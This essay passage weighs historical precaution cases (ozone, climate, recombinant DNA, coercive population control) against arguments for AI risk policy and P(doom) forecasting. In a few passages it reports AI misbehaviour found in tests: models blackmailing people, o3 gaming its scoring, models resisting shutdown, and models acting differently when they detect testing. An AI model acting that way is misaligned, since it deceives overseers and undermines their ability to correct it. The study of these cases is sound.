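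The ban on CFC sprays required little sacrifice. Inessential sprays such as deodorants produced over half of worldwide CFC releases, while home refrigerators, which matter far more to health, produced less than 1%. Manufacturers could switch to other propellants, which cost less but were flammable, or to pumps, which sprayed less evenly. Customers had already begun to avoid CFCs because of bad publicity. CFC releases from American sprays fell from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977, according to the Environmental Protection Agency's press release *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978).

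The gain didn't last, because refrigeration, foams and solvents used more and more CFCs. By 1985 American consumption was above its pre-1974 level, according to EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993). That year Joe Farman's British team reported that Antarctica was losing about 40% of its ozone each spring.

None of the Academy's estimates had allowed for anything like this. The models left out reactions on the surfaces of particles in polar clouds. Molina and Rowland had warned in 1974 that scientists knew essentially nothing about how chlorine reacts on particles. The Academy's reassuring calculation about a two-year delay had come from the same models.

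Scientists were still unsure what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole when it first made the news in late 1985, as RealClimate recounts. In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which froze CFC consumption at 1986 levels from 1989 and required countries to halve it by 1998. The treaty required regular scientific reviews. As evidence of harm to the ozone layer grew, the parties agreed in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996.

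Countries have now phased out over 99% of the substances that the treaty controls. Down To Earth's *World Ozone Day* (2025) reports projections that ozone will return to 1980 levels in 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The 2026 ozone hole was the largest in a decade because of an unusually strong polar vortex, but a NASA scientist in ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) estimates that it could have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. Slides published by CHE (2013) cite a United Nations estimate that action since 1987 has prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts.

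The American ban on CFCs in sprays and the Montreal Protocol rested on different evidence, though people often describe them as a single case of precaution. American regulators acted on the chemistry alone. The Protocol, which was much more demanding, came after scientists had observed a huge loss of ozone but before they had fully explained it.

### Greenhouse warming

The principle behind climate policy is older. Carbon dioxide lets sunlight in but absorbs some of the heat that the Earth gives off, as laboratory measurements had shown by the 1860s. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated what this means for temperature. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same amount of warming, which in modern notation gives

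ΔT = S × log₂(C/C₀).

ΔT is the eventual warming, C₀ and C are the carbon dioxide concentrations before and after the change, and S is the warming from one doubling. Arrhenius estimated S at 5 to 6 degrees Celsius. He expected a noticeable change to take centuries, and he welcomed the prospect because he lived in Sweden.

In 1979 a National Academy panel under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by 1.5 to 4.5 degrees Celsius. The panel had two main climate models, one giving about 2 degrees and the other about 4, and it added a margin of half a degree at each end. The United Nations climate panel gave the same range in 2013 and narrowed it to 2.5 to 4 degrees in 2021. Carbon dioxide has risen from about 280 parts per million before industrialization to about 430 today. Under Charney's range, that increase would eventually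 cause 0.9 to 2.8 degrees of warming. The planet gets warmer across that whole range, though the futures at the two ends would be very different.

Governments agreed in the 1992 climate convention that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. But the convention gave rich countries only a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990, and 2024 was the first calendar year more than 1.5 degrees Celsius warmer than pre-industrial times.

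In 1992, governments had a better-established principle about climate change than regulators had about CFCs in 1978, yet they did far less with it. Fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy, and the alternatives were expensive. The Stern Review, commissioned by the British government, later estimated that climate change could cost between 5% and 20% of economic output a year, compared with about 1% for cutting emissions. Even on those terms, it is hard to win voters' support for cuts they must pay for now when most of the benefit goes to people decades later.

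### Recombinant DNA

By the early 1970s biologists could insert DNA from one organism into another, which would copy it every time it divided. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and their alarm rested on the general principle that microbes multiply, so people may be unable to recall a dangerous one that escapes. Berg postponed the experiment, and in 1974 he and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to suspend the riskiest kinds of work.

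Nobody could estimate the chance of harm from recombinant DNA research, because the experiments that might reveal it were the ones in dispute. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safeguards that matched its apparent risk. The next year the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that banned a few experiments and set four levels of physical containment for the rest, from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed facilities. For some work, scientists also had to use weakened bacteria that could barely survive outside the laboratory.

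The rules delayed some projects and made others more expensive. Meanwhile, researchers tested the fear by putting DNA from a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 and had exempted most experiments by the early 1980s. Insulin from modified bacteria reached patients at about the same time, and no known epidemic has come from this research.

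James Watson, who had signed the 1974 appeal, came to regard it as a mistake. It may have been, but the lack of any disaster doesn't settle the question. If people take a hundred precautions, each against a separate 1% risk, about 99 will turn out to have been unnecessary. It is better to ask whether the safeguards were reasonable given what biologists knew in 1975. They probably were, since the work mostly continued and the rules were strict for only a few years.

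### The population principle

In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that an unchecked population doubles at regular intervals, while the food supply grows by at most its starting amount in each interval. He suggested an interval of 25 years. At those rates, after 200 years there would be 256 times as many people but at most nine times as much food.

By the late 1960s the world's population was growing by about 2% a year, fast enough to double in 35 years. In his 1968 bestseller *The Population Bomb*, the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. President Lyndon Johnson had already used food aid to press India to expand birth control. During its state of emergency from 1975 to 1977, India's government sterilized over eight million people in a single year. Officials had quotas, and some withheld wages or permits from people who refused. An official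 inquiry recorded more than 1,700 deaths connected with the operations. China's one-child policy, which began in 1980, applied similar reasoning on a larger scale.

There were famines in the 1970s, but they were far smaller than Ehrlich had predicted. Farmers planted new high-yielding crops, and India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. The world average also fell from about five births per woman in the 1960s to a little over two today, and birth rates fell in many countries that never used force to limit births. The population has more than doubled since 1968, and there is more food per person.

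Malthus's arithmetic was correct, but his principle failed because it did not account for people's ability to breed better wheat or choose to have two children instead of six. Some of that adaptation was a response to warnings like Ehrlich's, which partly justifies giving the warnings but does not excuse the sterilization policy. Sterilizing people in 1976 could have done almost nothing about a famine in the 1970s, because any children they would have had by then would have been small and eaten little. Even a correct prediction of famine would have been a better argument for grain reserves and voluntary contraception.

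### Why the results differed

Much of the difference between these cases comes from how well anyone had measured the process that would cause the harm, whether people had an affordable alternative, and whether a government could undo its policy.

| Case | Evidence when governments acted | Alternatives | Undoing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone, 1978 | Measured reactions, no observed loss | Other propellants and pumps | Easy |
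| Climate, 1992 | Measured absorption of heat, some observed warming | Mostly expensive | Easy |
| Recombinant DNA, 1976 | A plausible route to harm | Containment and weakened bacteria | Easy, and NIH did it |
| Population, 1960s and 1970s | Good records of past growth, poor grasp of how people would respond | Better crops, voluntary contraception | Often impossible for those sterilized |

Good evidence about the process was neither necessary nor sufficient for a sensible policy. Biologists had little of it in 1975 and still chose rules they could drop later, while climate negotiators achieved little despite having plenty of it. A weakly supported principle seems to do the most damage when a government uses it to justify drastic, permanent measures.

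The harm may also be permanent, which is a reason to act before the evidence is complete. CFCs already in the air go on destroying ozone for decades after production stops. Mégie (2006) lists this lag among the ideas the ozone case offers for harder environmental problems. Replacing CFCs worldwide in the mid-1970s, with chemicals and equipment already available, would probably have made the ozone hole smaller and its recovery earlier.

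Four cases can't show how often precaution succeeds, especially when they were chosen after their outcomes were known. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case studies from the European Environment Agency, includes many examples of harm caused by inaction. It also acknowledges that regulators have to balance that harm against the harm of being too restrictive. Collections of this kind will tend to miss inventions that excessive caution prevented, because their absence leaves no identifiable victims.

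### The California report's comparisons

California's governor asked for advice on AI policy in September 2024. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) based part of their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on historical cases. They argue that evidence for policy includes theory, simulation and comparison as well as observed harm. For example, they write that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do extensive damage without watching one explode.

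Bommasani and colleagues' closest parallel to acting on a principle is the early internet. Its designers built it for a small group of users who trusted one another, although researchers in the 1970s warned about poor computer security. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a program intended only to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5% to 10% of them within a day. The government prosecuted Morris but didn't fix the underlying weaknesses, which became much harder to fix once businesses had built on top of them. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that safety is easiest to build in early, and that the chance to do so may not last. This is plausible, but they don't show that rules written in the 1970s would have prevented today's attacks, or that an internet with stricter controls would have spread as widely.

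Studies had linked smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and tobacco companies confirmed the danger in their own research while publicly casting doubt on it. Oil companies did much the same with climate projections. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps, yet the institute played down the risk in a 1980 booklet. In both industries, the companies held specific evidence that outsiders needed. These cases strongly support disclosure, independent testing and protection for whistleblowers, all of which Bommasani and colleagues favour. The cases give much less support for restricting a technology when nobody, inside or outside the companies, has such evidence.

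Bommasani and colleagues also describe three successes: pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts. They grant that regulators could confine most of these products within borders, which they cannot do with computing, and that people cannot opt out of AI's effects on society the way they can protect themselves with a seat belt. They also say they don't mean to attribute the motives of oil and tobacco companies to AI developers. All the cases they discuss at length concern governments that did too little, and they include none like India's, in which the precaution itself did the damage. This omission matters less for the modest measures they discuss, such as reporting rules that would create some paperwork if they proved needless, than it would for a ban, which could do a great deal of harm.

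### Where people enter the mechanism

Ozone depletion, like harm from AI, depended partly on human decisions that were hard to predict. Spray-can sales collapsed before any ban, and then other uses of CFCs made up the difference. A common objection to comparing the two is that chlorine destroys ozone whatever anyone decides, while harm from AI depends on what companies build, who uses it and how institutions respond. The cases do differ in that developers can change how an AI model behaves, but no one could change how chlorine reacts with ozone. Anthropic, for example, trained later models to stop blackmailing people in its tests.

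The two main principles about AI, scaling laws and instrumental convergence, share some of the weakness of Malthus's argument, because people may adapt. Predicting future systems from a scaling law requires assuming that companies will keep buying more computation and that the rest of society won't change, much as Malthus made assumptions about births and farming. Instrumental convergence depends on which goals training produces, and developers are trying to influence those goals. Adaptation might therefore make both principles poor guides to the amount of harm, even if each is correct as stated.

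Adaptation doesn't always help, though. People had a strong interest in growing more food, but an AI company has an interest in selling more capable models and may fear that a competitor will overtake it if it slows down. The ozone negotiators faced a similar problem, because CFCs from every country mix in the same atmosphere and one country's increase could cancel another's cuts. A treaty solved it, with the help of substitutes that companies could sell. It is unclear what an AI company could sell instead, since its product is the capability itself. Regulators could also ban CFCs in hair spray while still allowing them in refrigerators, but the same general-purpose AI model may help one customer fix a program and another attack it.

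The recombinant DNA case may be the closest match, since researchers there also worried about their own technology when they had a plausible route to harm but very little data. It worked out well partly because NIH paid for much of the research and could attach conditions to the money. No single funder has comparable influence over the AI industry. NIH could also relax the rules with some confidence, because experiments on mice tested the risk of infection fairly directly. The equivalent experiments on AI are harder to trust, because some AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

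## When a principle is settled enough to act on

Governments had very different amounts of evidence when they acted on ozone, climate, recombinant DNA and population. Philosophers who write about precaution have tried to work out how much evidence is enough, and most start from a structure common to the many versions of the precautionary principle. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, Carter and Peterson build on work by Neil Manson and others and describe this structure as a three-part rule in which a remedy follows if a harm condition and a knowledge condition both hold.

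Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how much evidence of harm they require and what response they call for. One version might require governments to ban any activity that could possibly cause irreversible harm. Another might require people to switch to an alternative, where they can, if some scientific evidence shows that an activity will cause such harm. The 1998 Wingspread Statement, drafted by supporters of the principle, requires relatively little evidence, since it calls for precaution "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically".

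The knowledge condition is the hard one for AI, and Carter and Peterson show that it involves both how probable the harm is and how good our reasons are for believing that probability. Suppose we are certain that one project has a 30% chance of wiping out a species of salmon, but have only weak grounds for thinking that another has an 80% chance of doing so. It isn't obvious which project deserves the stricter rules. Similarly, METR's finding that o3 gamed its scoring in 0.7% of runs is a solid estimate of a low rate, while the claim that superintelligence would almost certainly seize power assigns a high probability on much weaker grounds.

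### Keeping out far-fetched harms

Nearly everyone agrees that precaution needs some minimum of evidence, since we can imagine almost any activity leading to disaster. Hopster (2021) reports in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits precaution to "realistic outcomes" and that Henry Shue speaks of an "anti-paranoia requirement". Both phrases describe what a standard should do, but neither explains how to decide which risks meet it. They exclude the fear that 5G phone masts will ruin people's health only because we already have scientific reasons to dismiss it.

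A *de minimis* threshold is more definite. The name comes from a legal maxim that courts should not concern themselves with trifles, and American food regulators applied the idea to cancer in the 1980s. Many substances can cause cancer in principle, but some food additives carry a lifetime risk as low as one in 19 billion, which is not worth spending money to reduce. The method works well if someone can estimate the risk, but Carter and Peterson ask what happens when the estimate is doubtful.

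Suppose a scientist puts the risk from a chemical at one in a billion, but there is only a 1% chance that this estimate is right. Multiplying the two numbers gives one in 100 billion, so the chemical seems safer the less we trust the scientist. That can't be right. The multiplication goes wrong because it treats the risk as zero whenever the estimate is mistaken. If the risk in that case were one in 100,000, the overall risk would be

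0.01 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.99 × 10⁻⁵ ≈ 10⁻⁵,

which is ten thousand times the scientist's figure. But I made up the one in 100,000, and in a real case somebody would have to make it up too.

Hopster replies that the puzzle disappears if we fix the outcome in advance as the worst one that the evidence makes realistic. For example, if climate models project that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century, doubts about the models might raise the realistic worst case to two metres. Anything higher is too far-fetched to plan for. Once the range allows for those doubts, weaker evidence for the worst case is a reason for less precaution. If scientists can say only that a catastrophe has a probability between 0.001% and 10%, he would plan for the 10%, much as a homeowner buys fire insurance when wildfires become more common nearby.

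Planning for the highest estimate works better for sea level than for AI, because physics limits how fast ice can melt. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil 2026) reviews peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI. One of those papers argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Another suggests that building AI on language models could reduce the chance of catastrophe to about 0.05%. If policymakers planned for the top of that range, whoever made the highest respectable estimate would in effect set policy.

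We need a way to judge which estimates are respectable. Hopster suggests looking at whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent evidence points the same way, how much experts agree, whether the system is prone to surprises, and whether anything similar has happened before. He accepts that the boundary of what counts as realistic will be vague, but points out that there are clear cases on either side. Melting ice and 5G are clear cases, but people disagree about which side an AI catastrophe is on.

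### How the cost of error changes the standard

Hopster accepts the common view that we need less evidence to act when the possible harm is greater, but only for harms that already meet a minimum standard of evidence. Without that minimum, anyone could justify a ban by describing a sufficiently terrible catastrophe.

Carter and Peterson argue that any sliding standard has a problem because people disagree about how bad a harm is. Losing a species of salmon may seem severe to an environmental regulator and minor to a construction company. If one person's alarm were enough to lower the standard, the standard would nearly always be low. Averaging everyone's views doesn't help much either, because developers tend to play down every harm and regulators to play up every harm, so the average may barely change with the real damage. This disagreement matters less for human extinction, which would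 be bad for the regulator and the company alike, than for the harms of precaution. A patient waiting for a new drug may judge a delay in AI research very differently from a healthy official.

The case for a sliding standard rests on *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. How much evidence we should require depends on how bad each mistake would be. Hospitals treat chest pain as a possible heart attack and accept many false alarms, because missing a real heart attack can kill the patient.

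A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. Let F be the cost of a precaution that turns out to be needless, M the net loss from failing to take it when the danger is real, and p the probability that the danger is real. Taking the precaution has the lower expected cost when

p > F/(F + M).

Suppose a reporting rule produces a net loss of 1 unit if the danger is not real and a net gain of 100 if it is. The rule is worth having if the probability that the danger is real is above 1/101, or about 1%. If a halt to development produces a net loss of 500 or a net gain of 1,000 in the same two cases, that probability must be above 500/1,500, or about 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, but the same evidence can be enough for one policy and far too little for another, so whether a principle is settled enough depends on what it is supposed to justify.

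Steel reports in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that critics of the argument from inductive risk object that accepting a claim is different from acting on it. A scientist could consider a danger unproven and still vote for precautions. That seems right about scientists, but it is little help to an official, who has to choose a standard of evidence for acting and will make mistakes under any standard.

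### Testing the remedy by the same standard

Critics say the precautionary principle is either trivial or incoherent. If it means only that we may act without complete certainty, no reasonable person disagrees. If it requires action against every plausible serious harm, it may also forbid that same action, because regulation can itself cause serious harm. Steel points out that a *de minimis* threshold doesn't solve this, since the harm from the precaution may pass the threshold too.

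Steel proposes two requirements instead. *Consistency* requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also count against it. *Efficiency* requires choosing the least costly precaution that meets the first requirement. He adds that comparing costs should not make scientific uncertainty an excuse for endless delay.

Consistency is an obstacle for anyone who wants to halt AI development because a catastrophe is merely possible, since a halt could also lead to catastrophe. It might delay a treatment that would have stopped a pandemic, or drive the work into secret military laboratories. Supporters of a halt therefore need a stricter knowledge condition, one that an AI catastrophe meets and these other scenarios do not. Yudkowsky and Soares can claim to have one, because they consider an AI catastrophe close to certain. A duty to report incidents meets the consistency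 requirement much more easily, because there is no comparably credible way for it to cause a disaster.

In *The Politics of Certainty*, the philosopher Stephen John argues that policymakers should sometimes act on claims that science has not established, but that procedural fairness may give them reasons to be very reluctant to do so. A company that loses its business because of an unproven claim can reasonably ask why officials chose that claim over all the other unproven ones, and whether they would have accepted equally weak evidence from the company. John suggests that limiting precautionary reasoning to major environmental or public health disasters may help. An engineered pandemic would clearly qualify. Loss of control over AI would also be harmful enough to qualify, but officials would still owe the company an explanation of why they took the threat seriously.

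### A strong argument or a one per cent chance

Thorstad thinks the case for existential risk from AI has attracted far more political attention than it has earned. He cites the 2023 British summit, the more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, and SB 1047, a California bill on the most capable models, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed. He argues that so much concern calls for "a correspondingly strong argument", and that the argument from power-seeking is not strong enough.

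This demand is reasonable, but public interest is an odd measure of how strong an argument has to be. It would be better to require stronger arguments for policies that would do more harm if they proved needless. A needless summit wastes some money and time, while a needless ban could do far more damage. Even modest policies use up money and attention, however, and Thorstad notes that doubts about speculative threats make spending on poverty, global health and climate change more attractive.

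The philosopher Richard Chappell sets a much lower threshold for action. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* (2026), he reasons that nothing in principle prevents artificial superintelligence, that we should allow at least a 1% chance of it within five years, and that we can't be confident humanity would survive it for long. He concludes that the risk warrants urgent research and precautionary measures, but leaves open what those measures should be.

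His 1% is the chance that the technology arrives, not the chance that it kills everyone. If we were 90% confident of surviving it, the chance of disaster would be 10% of 1%, or one in a thousand. In an earlier post, *X-Risk Agnosticism*, he wrote that global catastrophes deserve some investment unless we can put their probability as low as about one in a million. A one-in-a-thousand risk is about a thousand times that threshold.

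Readers of *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* disputed the 1% estimate. One argued that the chance in any decade is far lower, and that language models lack abilities that general intelligence would need, such as recognizing what they don't know how to do and learning it efficiently. Chappell answered that superintelligence is more likely in a decade that has already seen surprising progress than in an ordinary one. Another reader started from a 25% chance over a century, or 2.5% a decade if spread evenly, and cut that to 0.5% to be cautious. The reader still thought this worth worrying about, but admitted that the 25% might be much too high.

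Another objection is that nobody could show such a number to be wrong. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a 2% chance of arriving in the next decade and another gives it one in 50,000. If it doesn't arrive, the first person gave that result a 98% chance and the second gave it 99.998%, so it hardly favours either estimate. This is a good reason not to base expensive policies on the number alone. Regularities that yield predictions we can check sooner, as scaling laws do for loss, are more useful as a basis for such policies.

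Researchers can already study how models respond to shutdown or imperfect scoring, even if the results don't carry over fully to later systems. So the reader who doubted that language models would lead to superintelligence went too far in also calling research on its safety pointless because the technology doesn't exist yet. Chappell's argument therefore seems enough to justify research and inexpensive precautions. It doesn't show that a one per cent chance would justify a halt, and he doesn't claim that it does.

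### What the published arguments leave out

An argument can look stronger than it is if it leaves out some of its premises. Bareis and colleagues searched two large databases of academic journals in September 2024 and selected 81 papers on existential risk from AI. They found that almost none discussed what the predicted systems would depend on, such as chips, training data, server farms, investment and politics. Most treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. Many also gave probabilities and dates, which the reviewers think can make speculation look objective.

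Their review covers only part of the debate, since much of it takes place in books, blogs and reports. The omissions matter more for some conclusions than for others. A shortage of chips might delay a dangerous system by ten years without affecting the claim that it would be dangerous once built. But a government deciding what to do this year needs to know whether anyone could build such a system soon, and it can't learn that from a principle about what capable agents do. Proponents who state these conditions make their argument easier to test, because others can check whether the conditions hold.

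### Six tests for a general principle

Taken together, these debates suggest six tests for a principle that someone wants to base policy on:

1. *Success on new cases.* It predicted results that nobody had used to formulate it.
2. *A known mechanism.* Researchers can explain why it holds, and so where it might stop holding.
3. *Scope.* There is good reason to think that it covers the systems the policy would govern.
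4. *Independent support.* Different kinds of evidence agree, and would not all fail for the same reason.
5. *Survival of criticism.* Informed critics have tried to refute it, and the part that matters for policy is still standing.
6. *A definite consequence.* If it is true, some choices are better than others.

A successful prediction is weak evidence for a principle if a rival explanation predicted the same result. Suppose we consider the principle and its rival equally likely. If the result had a 95% chance under the principle and a 5% chance under the rival, our confidence in the principle should rise from 50% to 95%. If it had an 80% chance under the rival, our confidence should rise only to about 54%. The blackmail experiments have this weakness as evidence for instrumental convergence, because a model imitating human stories might also choose blackmail.

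The table applies the tests to the three principles. "Partly" means that a principle passes in a weaker form than its supporters often need.

| Test | Scaling laws | Instrumental convergence | Proxy gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases | Yes for loss, which small runs predict well for larger ones; partly for particular abilities | Partly: some models resisted shutdown during tasks, but clear instructions mostly stopped them | Yes: it has appeared in game-playing programs, language models and groups of agents |
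| Mechanism | Partly: theories explain some cases, using simplified models or small text collections | Yes for idealized agents: a wider choice of outcomes serves more goals | Yes: training strengthens whatever scores well, including exploits |
| Scope | Partly: good for larger models of similar design, doubtful for new designs and training methods | Weak: the proofs assume things about goals that may not hold for trained systems | Mostly: it covers any system trained hard on a flawed measure, though rates vary widely |
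| Independent support | Yes: several teams found similar curves in different kinds of data | Partly: several proofs agree on survival, but they share assumptions about goals | Yes: economists and AI researchers observed it separately |
| Criticism | Yes for the shape of the curve, though researchers have corrected the constants | Yes for the claim that survival is useful; no for the claim that AI would disempower humanity | Yes for the behaviour; critics mainly dispute what it reveals about motives |
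| Definite consequence | Partly: expect stronger models as computation grows, but not a particular harm | Partly: don't rely on a system to allow its own shutdown | Yes: don't treat a high test score as proof of safety |

Adding up the entries would be a mistake, because strength elsewhere doesn't make up for a failure on scope. Malthus's arithmetic was correct, for example, but it was no use to a government once people began to behave differently. Proxy gaming does best in the table partly because it is the least ambitious claim, with no prediction of how much harm will follow.

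The weak entry for instrumental convergence is the one its defenders are most likely to contest. They can fairly object that nobody can test the principle on a superintelligent system before one exists, and that waiting for such a test would defeat the purpose of precaution. But direct tests aren't the only way to extend a principle. In 1974, Molina and Rowland had not observed CFCs destroying the ozone layer, but they had good reason to think chlorine would react in the stratosphere much as it did in the laboratory. To make a similar case about AI, defenders would need evidence that training produces systems with the kinds of goals the proofs assume, and that these goals persist as the systems become more capable. Researchers can look for some of that evidence in existing models.

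## Whether policy needs probability forecasts

None of the six tests uses an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, yet public argument about the risk often focuses on a single number, P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. According to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says 99%, while Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, thinks the probability is effectively zero.

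Arguing from general principles may not avoid the problems with probability forecasts. Some reasons for distrusting the forecasts may also be reasons for distrusting the principles, and many forecasters think that nobody can act on a principle without assuming a probability.

### The case against the numbers

In their 2024 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of existential risk from AI. They see three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic and think all three fail for this risk.

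One way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and the cases it counts are its *reference class*. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think we can't use any of these to predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

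A forecaster can also work from a theory. No human has seen an asteroid impact that threatened civilization, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how big an impact would have to be to raise enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. Nobody has a comparable model for AI, where the unknowns include future inventions and how governments will respond to them.

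That leaves personal judgement, which a forecaster can defend by pointing to a good record on other questions. Someone who predicts elections well has earned some trust about elections, but few people would believe them if they announced that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly political. They argue that a state owes an explanation to the people it restricts, and that the explanation shouldn't rely on "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject". Their example is a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would take something valuable from many companies and individuals because of a speculative future harm. Probability estimates can also hide how little the public and officials agree about what the estimates mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her P(doom) was only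 15%.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reprinted their essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In the introduction, they explain that they object only to forecasts of existential risk, and Narayanan advises a forecasting panel. They accept forecasts of AI milestones, but warn that these often depend on narrow definitions. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but didn't think it meant much for policy, because the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

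### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

A long record can't show who is good at judging rare events. Many forecasting contests use the *logarithmic score*, which is the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Scores closer to zero are better. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and does not occur. A forecaster who said 0.1% scores −0.001, and one who said 1% scores −0.010. The second forecaster overestimated the risk tenfold but scored less than 0.01 lower than the first. On an ordinary question, a 70% forecast scores −0.36 if the event happens and −1.20 if it doesn't, so luck on such questions easily hides the error.

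Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event. F always reports it, but G never reports a probability below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G is wrong on only 1% of questions, and only slightly. They calculate that each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. With the Brier score, which is based on squared errors, each would need about a trillion. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

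That is too strong, because the figure of a hundred million applies when F and G answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, most of the luck cancels out, and a similar calculation gives roughly 100,000 questions. If those questions are all about events with true probabilities below 1%, about 1,000 are enough. Larger errors are easier to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events should expect about three of them to happen. If the true chance of each is one in a million, almost certainly none will. In practice, it is hard to find hundreds of comparable events, and for AI catastrophes there are none.

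Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring pushes estimates upwards. A forecaster who gives a zero chance to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so it is safer to guess high. Suppose a forecaster finds 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% equally believable as the true risk. The middle value is 0.1%, but reporting the average, about 3.4%, gives the best expected score. The average is also the right figure for calculating expected harm, so this is not really a distortion. But an official who sees only "3.4%" can't tell that nearly all of it comes from one pessimistic possibility.

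### The 2022 tournament

The most careful attempt to produce such numbers is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 89 of the 169 participants were experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons. The other 80 were *superforecasters*, people with an excellent record of forecasting events usually less than two years away. Participants first made forecasts alone, then revised them as they debated, first with members of their own group and later in mixed teams.

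Because nobody could be paid a prize for correctly predicting human extinction, the organizers rewarded participants for persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting one another's forecasts. They hoped this would encourage careful thought about questions that would not resolve for decades.

The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Estimates also varied widely within each group. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or higher, and another quarter gave close to zero.

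Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of argument did not materially change either side's views. They find this less puzzling if participants were looking for evidence to confirm their existing views and had little fear of soon being proved wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was.

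The format may be partly to blame. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time the details had faded. Another thought written comment threads were poorly suited to such complex subjects. Other commenters reported that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also reported that about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The 3% median therefore may not represent AI experts in general.

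More troublingly, in a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds, such as one in a thousand, instead of percentages. The size of the effect surprised an employee of the institute, but he or she expected a smaller one among tournament participants, who were more used to thinking about probabilities. That seems likely, though even a tenfold effect would be larger than the gap between the two medians.

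### Regulation without precise numbers

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), the law professor Matthew Tokson accepts that the risk is hard to quantify but does not think this is a reason to wait. He points out that governments have long regulated dangers they could not measure, including pandemics and genetic modification. He thinks governments can choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome when a new technology brings a nontrivial risk of catastrophe. He also objects that the ban on relying on beliefs that reasonable people can reject would invalidate a great many existing laws.

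He is right if the principle is absolute, because reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many drug laws and planning rules. Narayanan and Kapoor's version is more defensible. It requires the state to give a better explanation when a policy's burdens are heavy and fall unevenly. Under that version, a reporting duty for a few large companies would need much less justification than a ban on open models.

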